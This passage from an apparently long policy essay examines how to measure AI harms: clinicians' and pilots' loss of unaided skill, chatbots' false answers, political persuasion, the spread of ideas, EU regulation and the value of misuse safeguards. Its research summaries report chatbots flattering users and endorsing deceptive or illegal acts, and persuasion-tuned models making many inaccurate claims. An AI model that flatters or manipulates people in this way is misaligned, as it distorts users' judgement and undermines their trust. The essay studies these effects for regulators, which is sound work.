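As a hospital uses AI for more procedures, it collects less evidence about what its doctors can do alone. The times given for the hospital to notice a fall assume that it performs every procedure without AI. If it uses AI for nine procedures in ten, it has only 300 unaided ones a year, and it would take nearly three years to notice a 6-point fall and 98 years to notice a 1-point fall.

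Differences between doctors further increase the numbers a study needs. Comparing each doctor with their own past removes the fixed differences, but doctors also change by different amounts. Among the six experienced Norwegians, individual changes ranged from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 13.4, though much of that variation was chance. If the true changes had a standard deviation of 5 points, a study would need about 200 doctors to detect an average fall of 1 point, however many procedures each one performed, whereas the Polish study had 19.

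In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group to detect a 5-point change, but the same formula gives about 1,370. With the numbers they obtained, they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 5.5 points among the experienced doctors and nearly 8 points among the inexperienced ones. They acknowledge that the last phase may have been too small to detect modest effects.

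A 1-point fall would still matter. A 3% increase across a million patients followed for ten years would mean about 240 extra cancers, at the rate of 8 per 10,000 patients a year assumed above. No single hospital could detect the increase, and no patient could prove that a doctor's loss of skill had caused their cancer.

### Randomised tests on students and programmers

Random assignment provides the missing comparison group. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and the rest had only their textbook and notes. All the students then sat an exam without help.

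During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had no chatbot, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as that group. The students who scored lower did not think they had learned less, so a regulator relying on user complaints would have missed the harm.

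Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a task that required an unfamiliar Python library and let a random half use an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance. On a quiz without AI, they averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored much better than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

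Fifty-two people were enough to detect this loss because the quiz measured skill directly and the effect was large, about 0.74 standard deviations. The same formula, adapted to test scores, gives a required sample of 15.68/0.74² ≈ 29 people in each group. A colonoscopy gives only a yes-or-no result, which depends partly on whether the patient has any growths to find. Regulators will usually detect lost skill more easily with a designed test than with records of everyday work.

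These experiments also suggest an enforceable outcome-based rule. Regulators could require a company selling an AI maths tutor to show that students who practise with it do no worse in an unaided exam than students who practise with a textbook. Randomly assigning students to the two groups would provide a baseline and let regulators attribute any gap to the product. To detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the company would need about 1,570 students per group, which a large company could easily recruit. The rule would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which students use for homework whether or not it is sold as a tutor.

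Both experiments measured what people learned over a short period. Neither followed experienced professionals for years to see what skills they lost, which is the kind of loss the colonoscopy studies tried to measure.

### What aviation regulators did

Aviation has the longest record of rules against skill loss. Casner and colleagues trace some of them to research on how quickly pilots forget. A 1971 study found that well-learned control skills survived four months without flying, while memory for procedures and mental navigation deteriorated. US rules follow the same pattern. A pilot without passengers can still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but can fly by instruments only if the gap is six months or less. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

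These rules assume that pilots practise their skills whenever they fly. Automation has weakened that assumption. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that automated systems are in use for 90% of flying time. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. That July, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the plane slow down too much.

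Three years after the alert, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually and did not know whether the alert had changed anything. Only two of the nine randomly chosen airlines that auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of those told pilots to use the highest level of automation.

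Asking pilots how often they flew by hand would not have been a reliable way to measure their skill. In a 2010 study cited by the auditors, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The group's average scores for manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. Official tests could also miss weak manual skills. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during evaluations, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

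The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop measures of how well pilots monitor automated systems, and standards for whether they get enough manual practice. The FAA declined to base training on metrics and instead offered guidance on pilots' monitoring duties. On manual flying, it pointed to a 2013 training rule that airlines had to follow by 2019. The rule requires simulator practice in recovering from stalls, flying slowly and coping with unreliable speed readings. Pilots must also learn to fly arrivals and departures by hand and pass a test on it. In 2022 the FAA added a nonbinding advisory circular on managing the flight path, which encourages airlines to set policies for manual flying.

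The hand-flying test is the most useful part of this record for other regulators. It sets an absolute standard, like the limit on a power station's sulphur dioxide, so an examiner can fail a pilot without knowing how good the pilot used to be or whether the autopilot is to blame. But the airline, not the autopilot's maker, bears the cost, just as the hospital bears the cost of keeping its doctors in practice. Pilots who still pass can also get steadily worse for years without the FAA noticing, unless it tracks scores as well as passes.

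Researchers are still working out which skills to test. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US simulator study completed in 2024, compared 24 pilots, some of whom met the recent-experience rule while others had been away from flying for up to two years. Knowledge of how the automated systems work appeared to fade more than other knowledge, and gathering and combining information seemed more vulnerable than planning or communicating. Time away from flying did not fully explain the losses, so a rule that counts only recent flights may miss some pilots who need practice. With eight pilots in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences.

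### Rules for clinicians

Medicine has relied more on counting cases. US regulations require doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 every two years, and the Polish trainees in Orzeszko's study had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The number of cases was a reasonable proxy for skill when every case required the doctor's full attention. The mammogram rule does not distinguish between readings with and without AI, so a radiologist could meet it while relying on AI for every reading.

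AI can also reduce the number of cases each person handles. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found. A radiologist who used to read 1,200 mammograms in two years would read about 670 after such a cut, well below the American minimum. A clinic could keep its radiologists above the minimum by employing fewer of them, but then fewer people would have the skill.

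Colonoscopy guidelines come closer to an outcome-based rule. They recommend that doctors find adenomas in at least 25% of patients, and the Polish doctors' unaided rate fell below that, from 28.4% to 22.4%. But a hospital that calculates the rate over all procedures, most of them done with AI, could still report a rate well above 25%. Publishing separate figures for assisted and unaided procedures would fix this with little extra work, as long as doctors still do enough unaided procedures.

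Professional bodies have mostly responded with training. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI, which also covers doctors who distrust the software too much. Whether such courses prevent over-reliance is unclear. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through cases with a chatbot. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the doctors from the errors.

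The remit of Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) covered clinical practice as well as devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which set up the Commission, summarised its recommendations in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). They include staged authorisation of new AI models, continuous monitoring of devices in use, a public source of safety information and stronger enforcement powers. The summary contains no proposal to measure how clinicians perform without AI. The MHRA's guide, *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), lists stronger training and support for professional judgement among the possible benefits for clinicians. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's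 Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

Monitoring only the devices would not reveal deskilling, because a device can perform as well as it did when it was approved while the doctors who use it get worse. In the earlier example, the software's own detection rate stays at 80% throughout.

Britain's breast screening programme offers a model for testing people's skill. Its readers take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they interpret sets of mammograms with known diagnoses. The test doesn't affect patients' care because the cases are old. Colonoscopy skill is harder to test because finding a growth depends on how the doctor moves the camera, and switching AI off for live patients may deprive them of better detection. Sánchez proposes regular audits of clinicians' competence without AI, but says researchers should test the idea first.

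### Whether lost skill matters if the tool is reliable

Many people would reply that losing a skill doesn't matter if the tool works. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and few people think they should learn. If AI finds more cancers than doctors ever did, patients are better off, even if doctors could no longer detect cancers well without it.

The reply is often right, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose AI raises detection by a points when it is on, and reliance lowers detection by b points when it is off. If doctors use AI in a share s of procedures, average detection improves as long as

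s > b/(a + b).

With the 14.4-point gain from the randomised trial and the 6-point loss from Poland, hospitals have to use AI in more than 29% of procedures for patients to benefit overall. Most hospitals that buy the software could do that. But several studies of everyday practice have found little or no gain, and the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. If the gain is 2 points, hospitals have to use AI in more than 75% of procedures, and if there is no gain, any loss of skill leaves patients worse off.

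The calculation treats the tool as either on or off, but a tool can also be in use and wrong. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers that Sánchez reviews, the typical reader working alone spotted 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, but only 39% when using the AI. If an AI misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers, readers would leave about 15 undetected at the first rate and about 31 at the second. Readers without AI might miss hundreds, so the tool would still be worth having, but about half of the 31 missed cancers would be due to readers' reliance on it. The study used a small set of deliberately difficult cases, so the real proportion may be lower.

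Loss of skill matters for regulation because many AI rules depend on a person catching the machine's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can spot malfunctions and override the output. In a mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A government that accepts the loss of unaided skill is therefore weakening one of its main safeguards, and it should require a replacement, such as a second independent system.

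Some losses are also hard to reverse. A hospital where a few doctors have lost a skill can retrain them, or send patients elsewhere when the software fails. If a whole profession has trained with the same product, there may be nobody left to teach the skill, and every hospital will need it at once if the product fails. The case for preserving skill is strongest where failures would hit everyone at the same time and people would have to take over immediately, as in a cockpit. It is weak where the task can wait until the tool is working again, as with most programming. However, programmers who cannot find errors in code will struggle to check what an AI has written.

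## Damage to public knowledge and reasoning

Epistemic degradation, a decline in how well people or a society form accurate, independent and varied beliefs, is harder to measure than lost skill. A hospital can switch off its software and test its doctors without it, but nobody can do the same for a whole society. Researchers have studied five parts of the problem separately: false answers from chatbots, political persuasion, flattery that confirms what users already think, ideas becoming more alike, and falling traffic to the newspapers and websites that produce knowledge.

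### False answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, mostly because of its sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%.

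The raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and they asked the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The share of answers in which BBC raters found significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in this one.

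Other audits measure different things. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spreading online for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It words some of its prompts as if the user already believed the claim or wanted to spread it. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's findings on elections.

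| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard | Repeating a false claim | More than 28% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| EBU and BBC | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

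A regulator could set a limit on any of these rates, but a chatbot that met one limit might fail another. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the best average source quality of the chatbots tested, yet 41% of its answers contained a false claim, against 25% for Gemini. Some of the errors were small, such as a share price wrong by a few dollars. Results can also depend on the day of the test. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive questions, but some gave outdated information as current, and one failed to keep to a coherent answer.

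A chatbot's error rate alone doesn't show harm, because people would otherwise have got their information somewhere else. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines, using 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

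The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* comes closer to measuring what people end up believing. In randomised trials, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by about as much in the chatbot group as in the search engine group. This was true even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be persuasive. From a survey around the 2024 general election, the Institute also estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice.

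Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Both results come from short sessions that researchers arranged, so they don't show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot about everything for five years. But they mean a regulator can't assume the average effect is harmful.

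### Persuasion

Chatbots can change people's political opinions as well as talk them out of conspiracy theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The average persuasive conversation shifted their ratings by 9.4 points relative to a control group, and roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

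The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims.

Chatbots' advantage over people seems to come from how much they can write and how quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A regulator could therefore weaken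 AI persuasion with a design rule capping the length of political messages, without measuring anyone's beliefs. But the cap would also remove information from accurate answers.

Changes in people's opinions may be a poor guide to what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.5, so there could still be a fairly strong link. But in the second study, a fact-heavy strategy that was among the best at changing opinions was the worst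 of eight at getting signatures.

To see how far these results are from an effect on a society, suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to hold one such conversation, and 40% of the 9.4-point effect survives for a month. The average opinion of all voters moves by

0.01 × 0.4 × 9.4 ≈ 0.04 points.

If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, a pollster would need to interview about 10 million people before the campaign and 10 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in average opinion. The campaign would have to reach about 27% of voters to move the average by one point. A much smaller campaign could still matter in a close race if it concentrated on a few districts.

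It is uncertain whether people would have these conversations without being paid. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations about political subjects and found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' messages. People mostly wanted help with things like taxes, courts and state services rather than an argument.

Attributing harm to one feature of a conversation is harder than measuring the effect of the whole conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that researchers can randomly assign people to a rude chatbot, but a therapist and an internet troll will then have very different conversations with it. The experiment shows the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, and isolating the effect of the rudeness requires more assumptions. A regulator who wanted to ban one technique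 would face this problem.

### Flattery

Chatbots also change people's beliefs through sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it.

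In one of those experiments, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, participants who talked with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A regulator who relied on complaints or satisfaction scores would therefore rank the more harmful product higher, and a company that trains its model on users' approval has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

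Those experiments concerned personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on political topics with about 3,300 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable ones. These findings are closer to damage to public debate, but they show changes in individuals after a few minutes, and nobody has compared a town whose residents use flattering chatbots with one whose residents don't.

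A company can test its own model for flattery before release. An outcome-based rule could limit the gap between how often the model endorses a behaviour and how often a panel of people does. Someone would have to choose the panel, since people who answer questions on an internet forum may be harsher than a user's friends.

### Sameness of ideas

If millions of people ask the same few models for ideas, they may end up with the same ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver, so using several chatbots instead of one would have added little variety.

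Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write a very short story and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also roughly a tenth more alike. Each writer gained from the tool while readers as a group got a narrower choice, so the harm has no individual plaintiff.

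A regulator can easily measure how similar AI models' answers are by asking many models the same question, without involving users. The effect on a society's ideas is much harder to measure, because people also read books, argue with each other and edit what a chatbot gives them, and because television and school textbooks made ideas more uniform before chatbots existed.

### Lost traffic to the sources of knowledge

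Chatbots depend on newspapers, reference sites and forums for much of their information, but may take away the visitors who fund those sources. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The EBU and BBC audit cites the *Financial Times*, which reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search engines. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary and 15% where it did not.

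The Pew comparison is not an experiment. Google shows summaries mostly for certain kinds of question, and people may be less likely to click after asking those questions even without a summary. A newspaper's traffic can also fall because Google changed its ranking or because readers moved to video.

The strongest evidence about the supply of knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared its activity with that of similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Most studies of media lack such a baseline. The study doesn't show that programmers know less, since they may be getting good answers from the chatbot. The harm would come later, if nobody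 writes public answers about new software for people or future models to learn from.

### Why trust surveys can't settle the cause

A fall in trust in the media may be a sign of damage to public debate, but it is hard to attribute to AI. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the Reuters Institute's annual survey, in which trust in news fell to 37%, the lowest since 2015, and 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. The fall in trust coincided with the use of chatbots, but also with elections, wars and the continuing shift to social media.

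The size and timing of the fall also make AI an unlikely main cause. The same survey recorded 38% in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and 40% in 2025. Chatbots could have caused the whole 3-point fall since 2025 through their own users only if about 30% of the people who use them for news had lost trust because of them.

Lower trust isn't clearly bad. If newspapers get worse, a well-informed public should trust them less, and the UK AI Security Institute's trials show that people can rate false claims lower after using a chatbot. Surveys can't be used to distinguish justified doubt from cynicism. A regulator that fined companies whenever trust fell would also punish AI developers for scandals at newspapers.

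### The EU's duty to assess risks to civic discourse

EU law already requires large online platforms and search engines to address risks to public debate. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from their services at least once a year. These include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", which the Act does not define. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

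This is a process rule. A company breaks it by assessing a risk badly or doing too little about it, so the Commission does not have to prove that citizens reason worse than they did before. Someone still has to decide how large the risk is, and the companies make the first estimate.

The first assessments became public in late 2024. Platforms typically scored each risk by its severity and likelihood, listed their safeguards, and then gave a lower score for the risk that remained. The figures they publish to support these scores mostly describe their own enforcement, such as posts removed, fake accounts closed and advertisements rejected. Some also estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks their rules. None of these figures measures what users believe, and a rise in removals could mean better enforcement or more falsehoods being posted.

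In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign organisations, criticised the reports for concentrating on harmful posts by users and paying much less attention to the design of the services, including the algorithms that choose what people see. It also found that the reports contained little data on whether the safeguards worked. Because the Act sets no standard for healthy civic discourse, auditors had to judge companies largely against the companies' own definitions and procedures.

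Outsiders have shown that they can measure misleading content the same way across platforms. In September 2025 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners searched six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for posts on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They judged about 20% of the sampled posts on TikTok misleading, compared with 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on both Instagram and YouTube, and 2% on LinkedIn. A regulator could track this figure each year and compare companies on it. However, it measures how much misleading material is available, and a platform might reduce it by removing a lot of legitimate argument.

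Researcher access could add evidence that platforms now keep to themselves. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, mention the results of companies' own tests of new features. Those tests often have random comparison groups, which surveys lack. But researchers can't order new experiments under Article 40, so they may find that a company never tested the effect they care about.

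In December 2023 the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, partly over whether the company's measures against information manipulation protected civic discourse. Two years later it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. Officials can check each of these from the product itself, and the fine did not rest on damage to public debate. The question about information manipulation remained open.

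In December 2024, the European Commission opened a case on how TikTok managed the risks that its recommendation system and political advertising posed to Romania's presidential election. Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the first round after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the little-known candidate who came first. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed, and the Commission does not need that number to find a breach.

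### ChatGPT under the Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI does not have to meet the additional duties, including the risk assessment, until January 2027.

The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many people use the chatbot without searching the web. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the assessment could leave out many of the conversations where flattery and persuasion would occur.

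Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that Article 34 lists media pluralism as a separate concern, so OpenAI should have to assess how its choice of citations affects publishers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites. If Google's data include searches where it randomly showed or withheld a summary, the group could measure the effect far better than Pew could from browsing records.

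### The ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of influence. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

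The preamble to the Act mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time" in a passage on the neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. The wording of the manipulation ban doesn't exclude slow harm either, but slow harm is hard to fit to its conditions. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's political views every day for two years, until she is certain of things she used to doubt. No single conversation impaired her judgment appreciably, she may have made no decision because of the chatbot, and being too certain is not obviously a significant harm. Showing that she would have thought differently without the chatbot would require the missing counterfactual, Y₀.

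The ban is also poorly suited to the persuasion measured in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models change minds mainly by supplying information, which is how people would want to be persuaded if the information were accurate. A company that tells its model to argue for a tax cut with true facts isn't manipulating anyone in the legal sense. If 30% of the model's facts are wrong, a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposefully deceptive, even though the evidence suggests that errors can be an unintended by-product.

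A separate part of the AI Act deals with influence on whole populations. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to evaluate their most capable models for four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risk, as the Digital Services Act does, but sets no limit on how far public opinion may move.

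### Who decides what good reasoning is

Many people would object to any of these laws because they think no government should define good public reasoning. A regulator that measures false beliefs has to decide which beliefs are false, and on contested subjects officials are often wrong or have an interest in the answer. Early in 2020, for example, health authorities in several countries advised the public against wearing masks, then reversed their advice within months. A company that faced fines for "misinformation" that spring might have suppressed people who recommended masks, who turned out to be right.

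American courts have accepted this objection. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal judges blocked laws in California and Hawaii against deceptive AI-generated election material because the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that heavy restrictions could make models refuse to discuss sensitive subjects, making them less useful for education and research. That would be a real loss if chatbots inform people as well as search engines do.

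Supporters of regulation reply that rules can target conduct and disclosure without restricting opinions. A law can forbid a company to run thousands of fake accounts, impersonate a candidate or hide who paid for a message, whether the message is true or false. It can also require a chatbot to identify itself as AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that such information has an effect. In two studies, brief warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI conversations by about 46% (95% interval 33% to 58%). But people who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it, and a warning that makes them doubt everything a chatbot says could also make the chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs.

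Disclosure rules are still partly open to the free-speech objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as disinformation, because the state would be compelling them to speak on controversial questions. Much of what Europe's Digital Services Act requires could face a similar challenge if enacted in the United States. Rules about fake accounts and hidden payments are easier to defend because they concern deception about who is speaking, but they wouldn't cover a chatbot that openly flatters its users.

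### Rating the reach of influence operations

Governments and companies do try to measure organised attempts to mislead the public. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020. It rates an operation by how far its material travels:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
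| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond its first community on any of them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The scale rates operations by events that outsiders can observe, so two investigators would often agree on a rating without knowing what anyone believes. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that none of the first five operations it had exposed rated higher than category 2.

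OpenAI presented similar evidence in October 2026, when it announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the results in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of invented journalists, but their AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. Depending on the outlets, the Iranian campaign might reach category 4 even if almost nobody read the articles.

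A campaign's reach can be a poor guide to its effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the Internet Research Agency posts they could have seen on Twitter before the 2016 election. The agency was a Russian troll farm whose accounts posed as ordinary users. Its posts drew millions of views, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of those users were already strongly Republican and needed no persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and one campaign, and it could not have detected an effect of a few hundredths of a percentage point across the whole electorate.

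OpenAI also chooses which operations to publish and how to describe their reach, and outsiders don't have the account records to check its choices. A penalty based on reach would make that problem worse. An operation can move up the scale because journalists exposed it or a government issued a denial, so a company that announced its discoveries promptly might look worse than one that kept quiet.

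## Misuse that was prevented

An influence campaign leaves posts and articles that investigators can trace, but an attack that a safeguard stopped early usually leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

Suppose that, without safeguards, people would use an AI model to carry out one serious attack every ten years on average, and that a good safeguard stops 90% of attacks. The chance of a year with no attacks is then about 90% without the safeguard and 99% with it. A regulator who initially thinks a company's safeguard is equally likely to be good or useless should be only 52% confident that it is good after one year with no attacks, and would need about 33 such years to reach 95%. If nobody wants to carry out an attack, there will be none whether or not the safeguard works, so the regulator can't learn whether it works from even a very long record.

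An attack would be much stronger evidence. One in the first year should cut the regulator's confidence in the safeguard from 50% to about 9%. But a rule that penalises companies only after an attack would leave a company with a useless safeguard unpunished in nine years out of ten, and people might already have died by the time the regulator had this evidence.

### Prevented harm as a product

The harm that a safeguard prevents is the product of four terms:

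prevented harm = B × p × r × D

B is the number of attempts that the safeguard blocks, p is the chance that each would otherwise have succeeded, r is the chance that the person had no other way to get the same result, and D is the damage a successful attempt would have done.

A company can count B, but it has to decide what counts as an attempt, since a crime novelist and a poisoner may type the same question. Analysts can estimate D from past disasters or from scenarios, as insurers do for terrorism. Nobody observes p or r, because both describe what would have happened if the company had not blocked the request.

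Suppose a company blocks 1,000 requests for help with an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of having no other route, the company prevented $20 million of expected harm. If the chance of success could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of having no other route anywhere from 5% to 50%, then blocking the same 1,000 requests could have prevented anywhere from $0.5 million to $500 million of expected harm.

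Averages can also mislead, because the people most likely to succeed tend to have the most alternatives. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 are novices with no other route and no chance of success, while the other ten are experts who each have a 1% chance of success and could manage without the model nine times out of ten. The average p is 1 in 10,000 and the average r is 99%, so multiplying them gives about 0.1 attacks prevented. The true figure is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth as large.

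The formula leaves out people who never try because they expect the model to refuse. It also assumes a person either has another route or doesn't, when the other route might just be slower. A safeguard that delays an attack by a year can be very useful if the police use that year to find the attacker.

### Why counts of blocked attempts mislead

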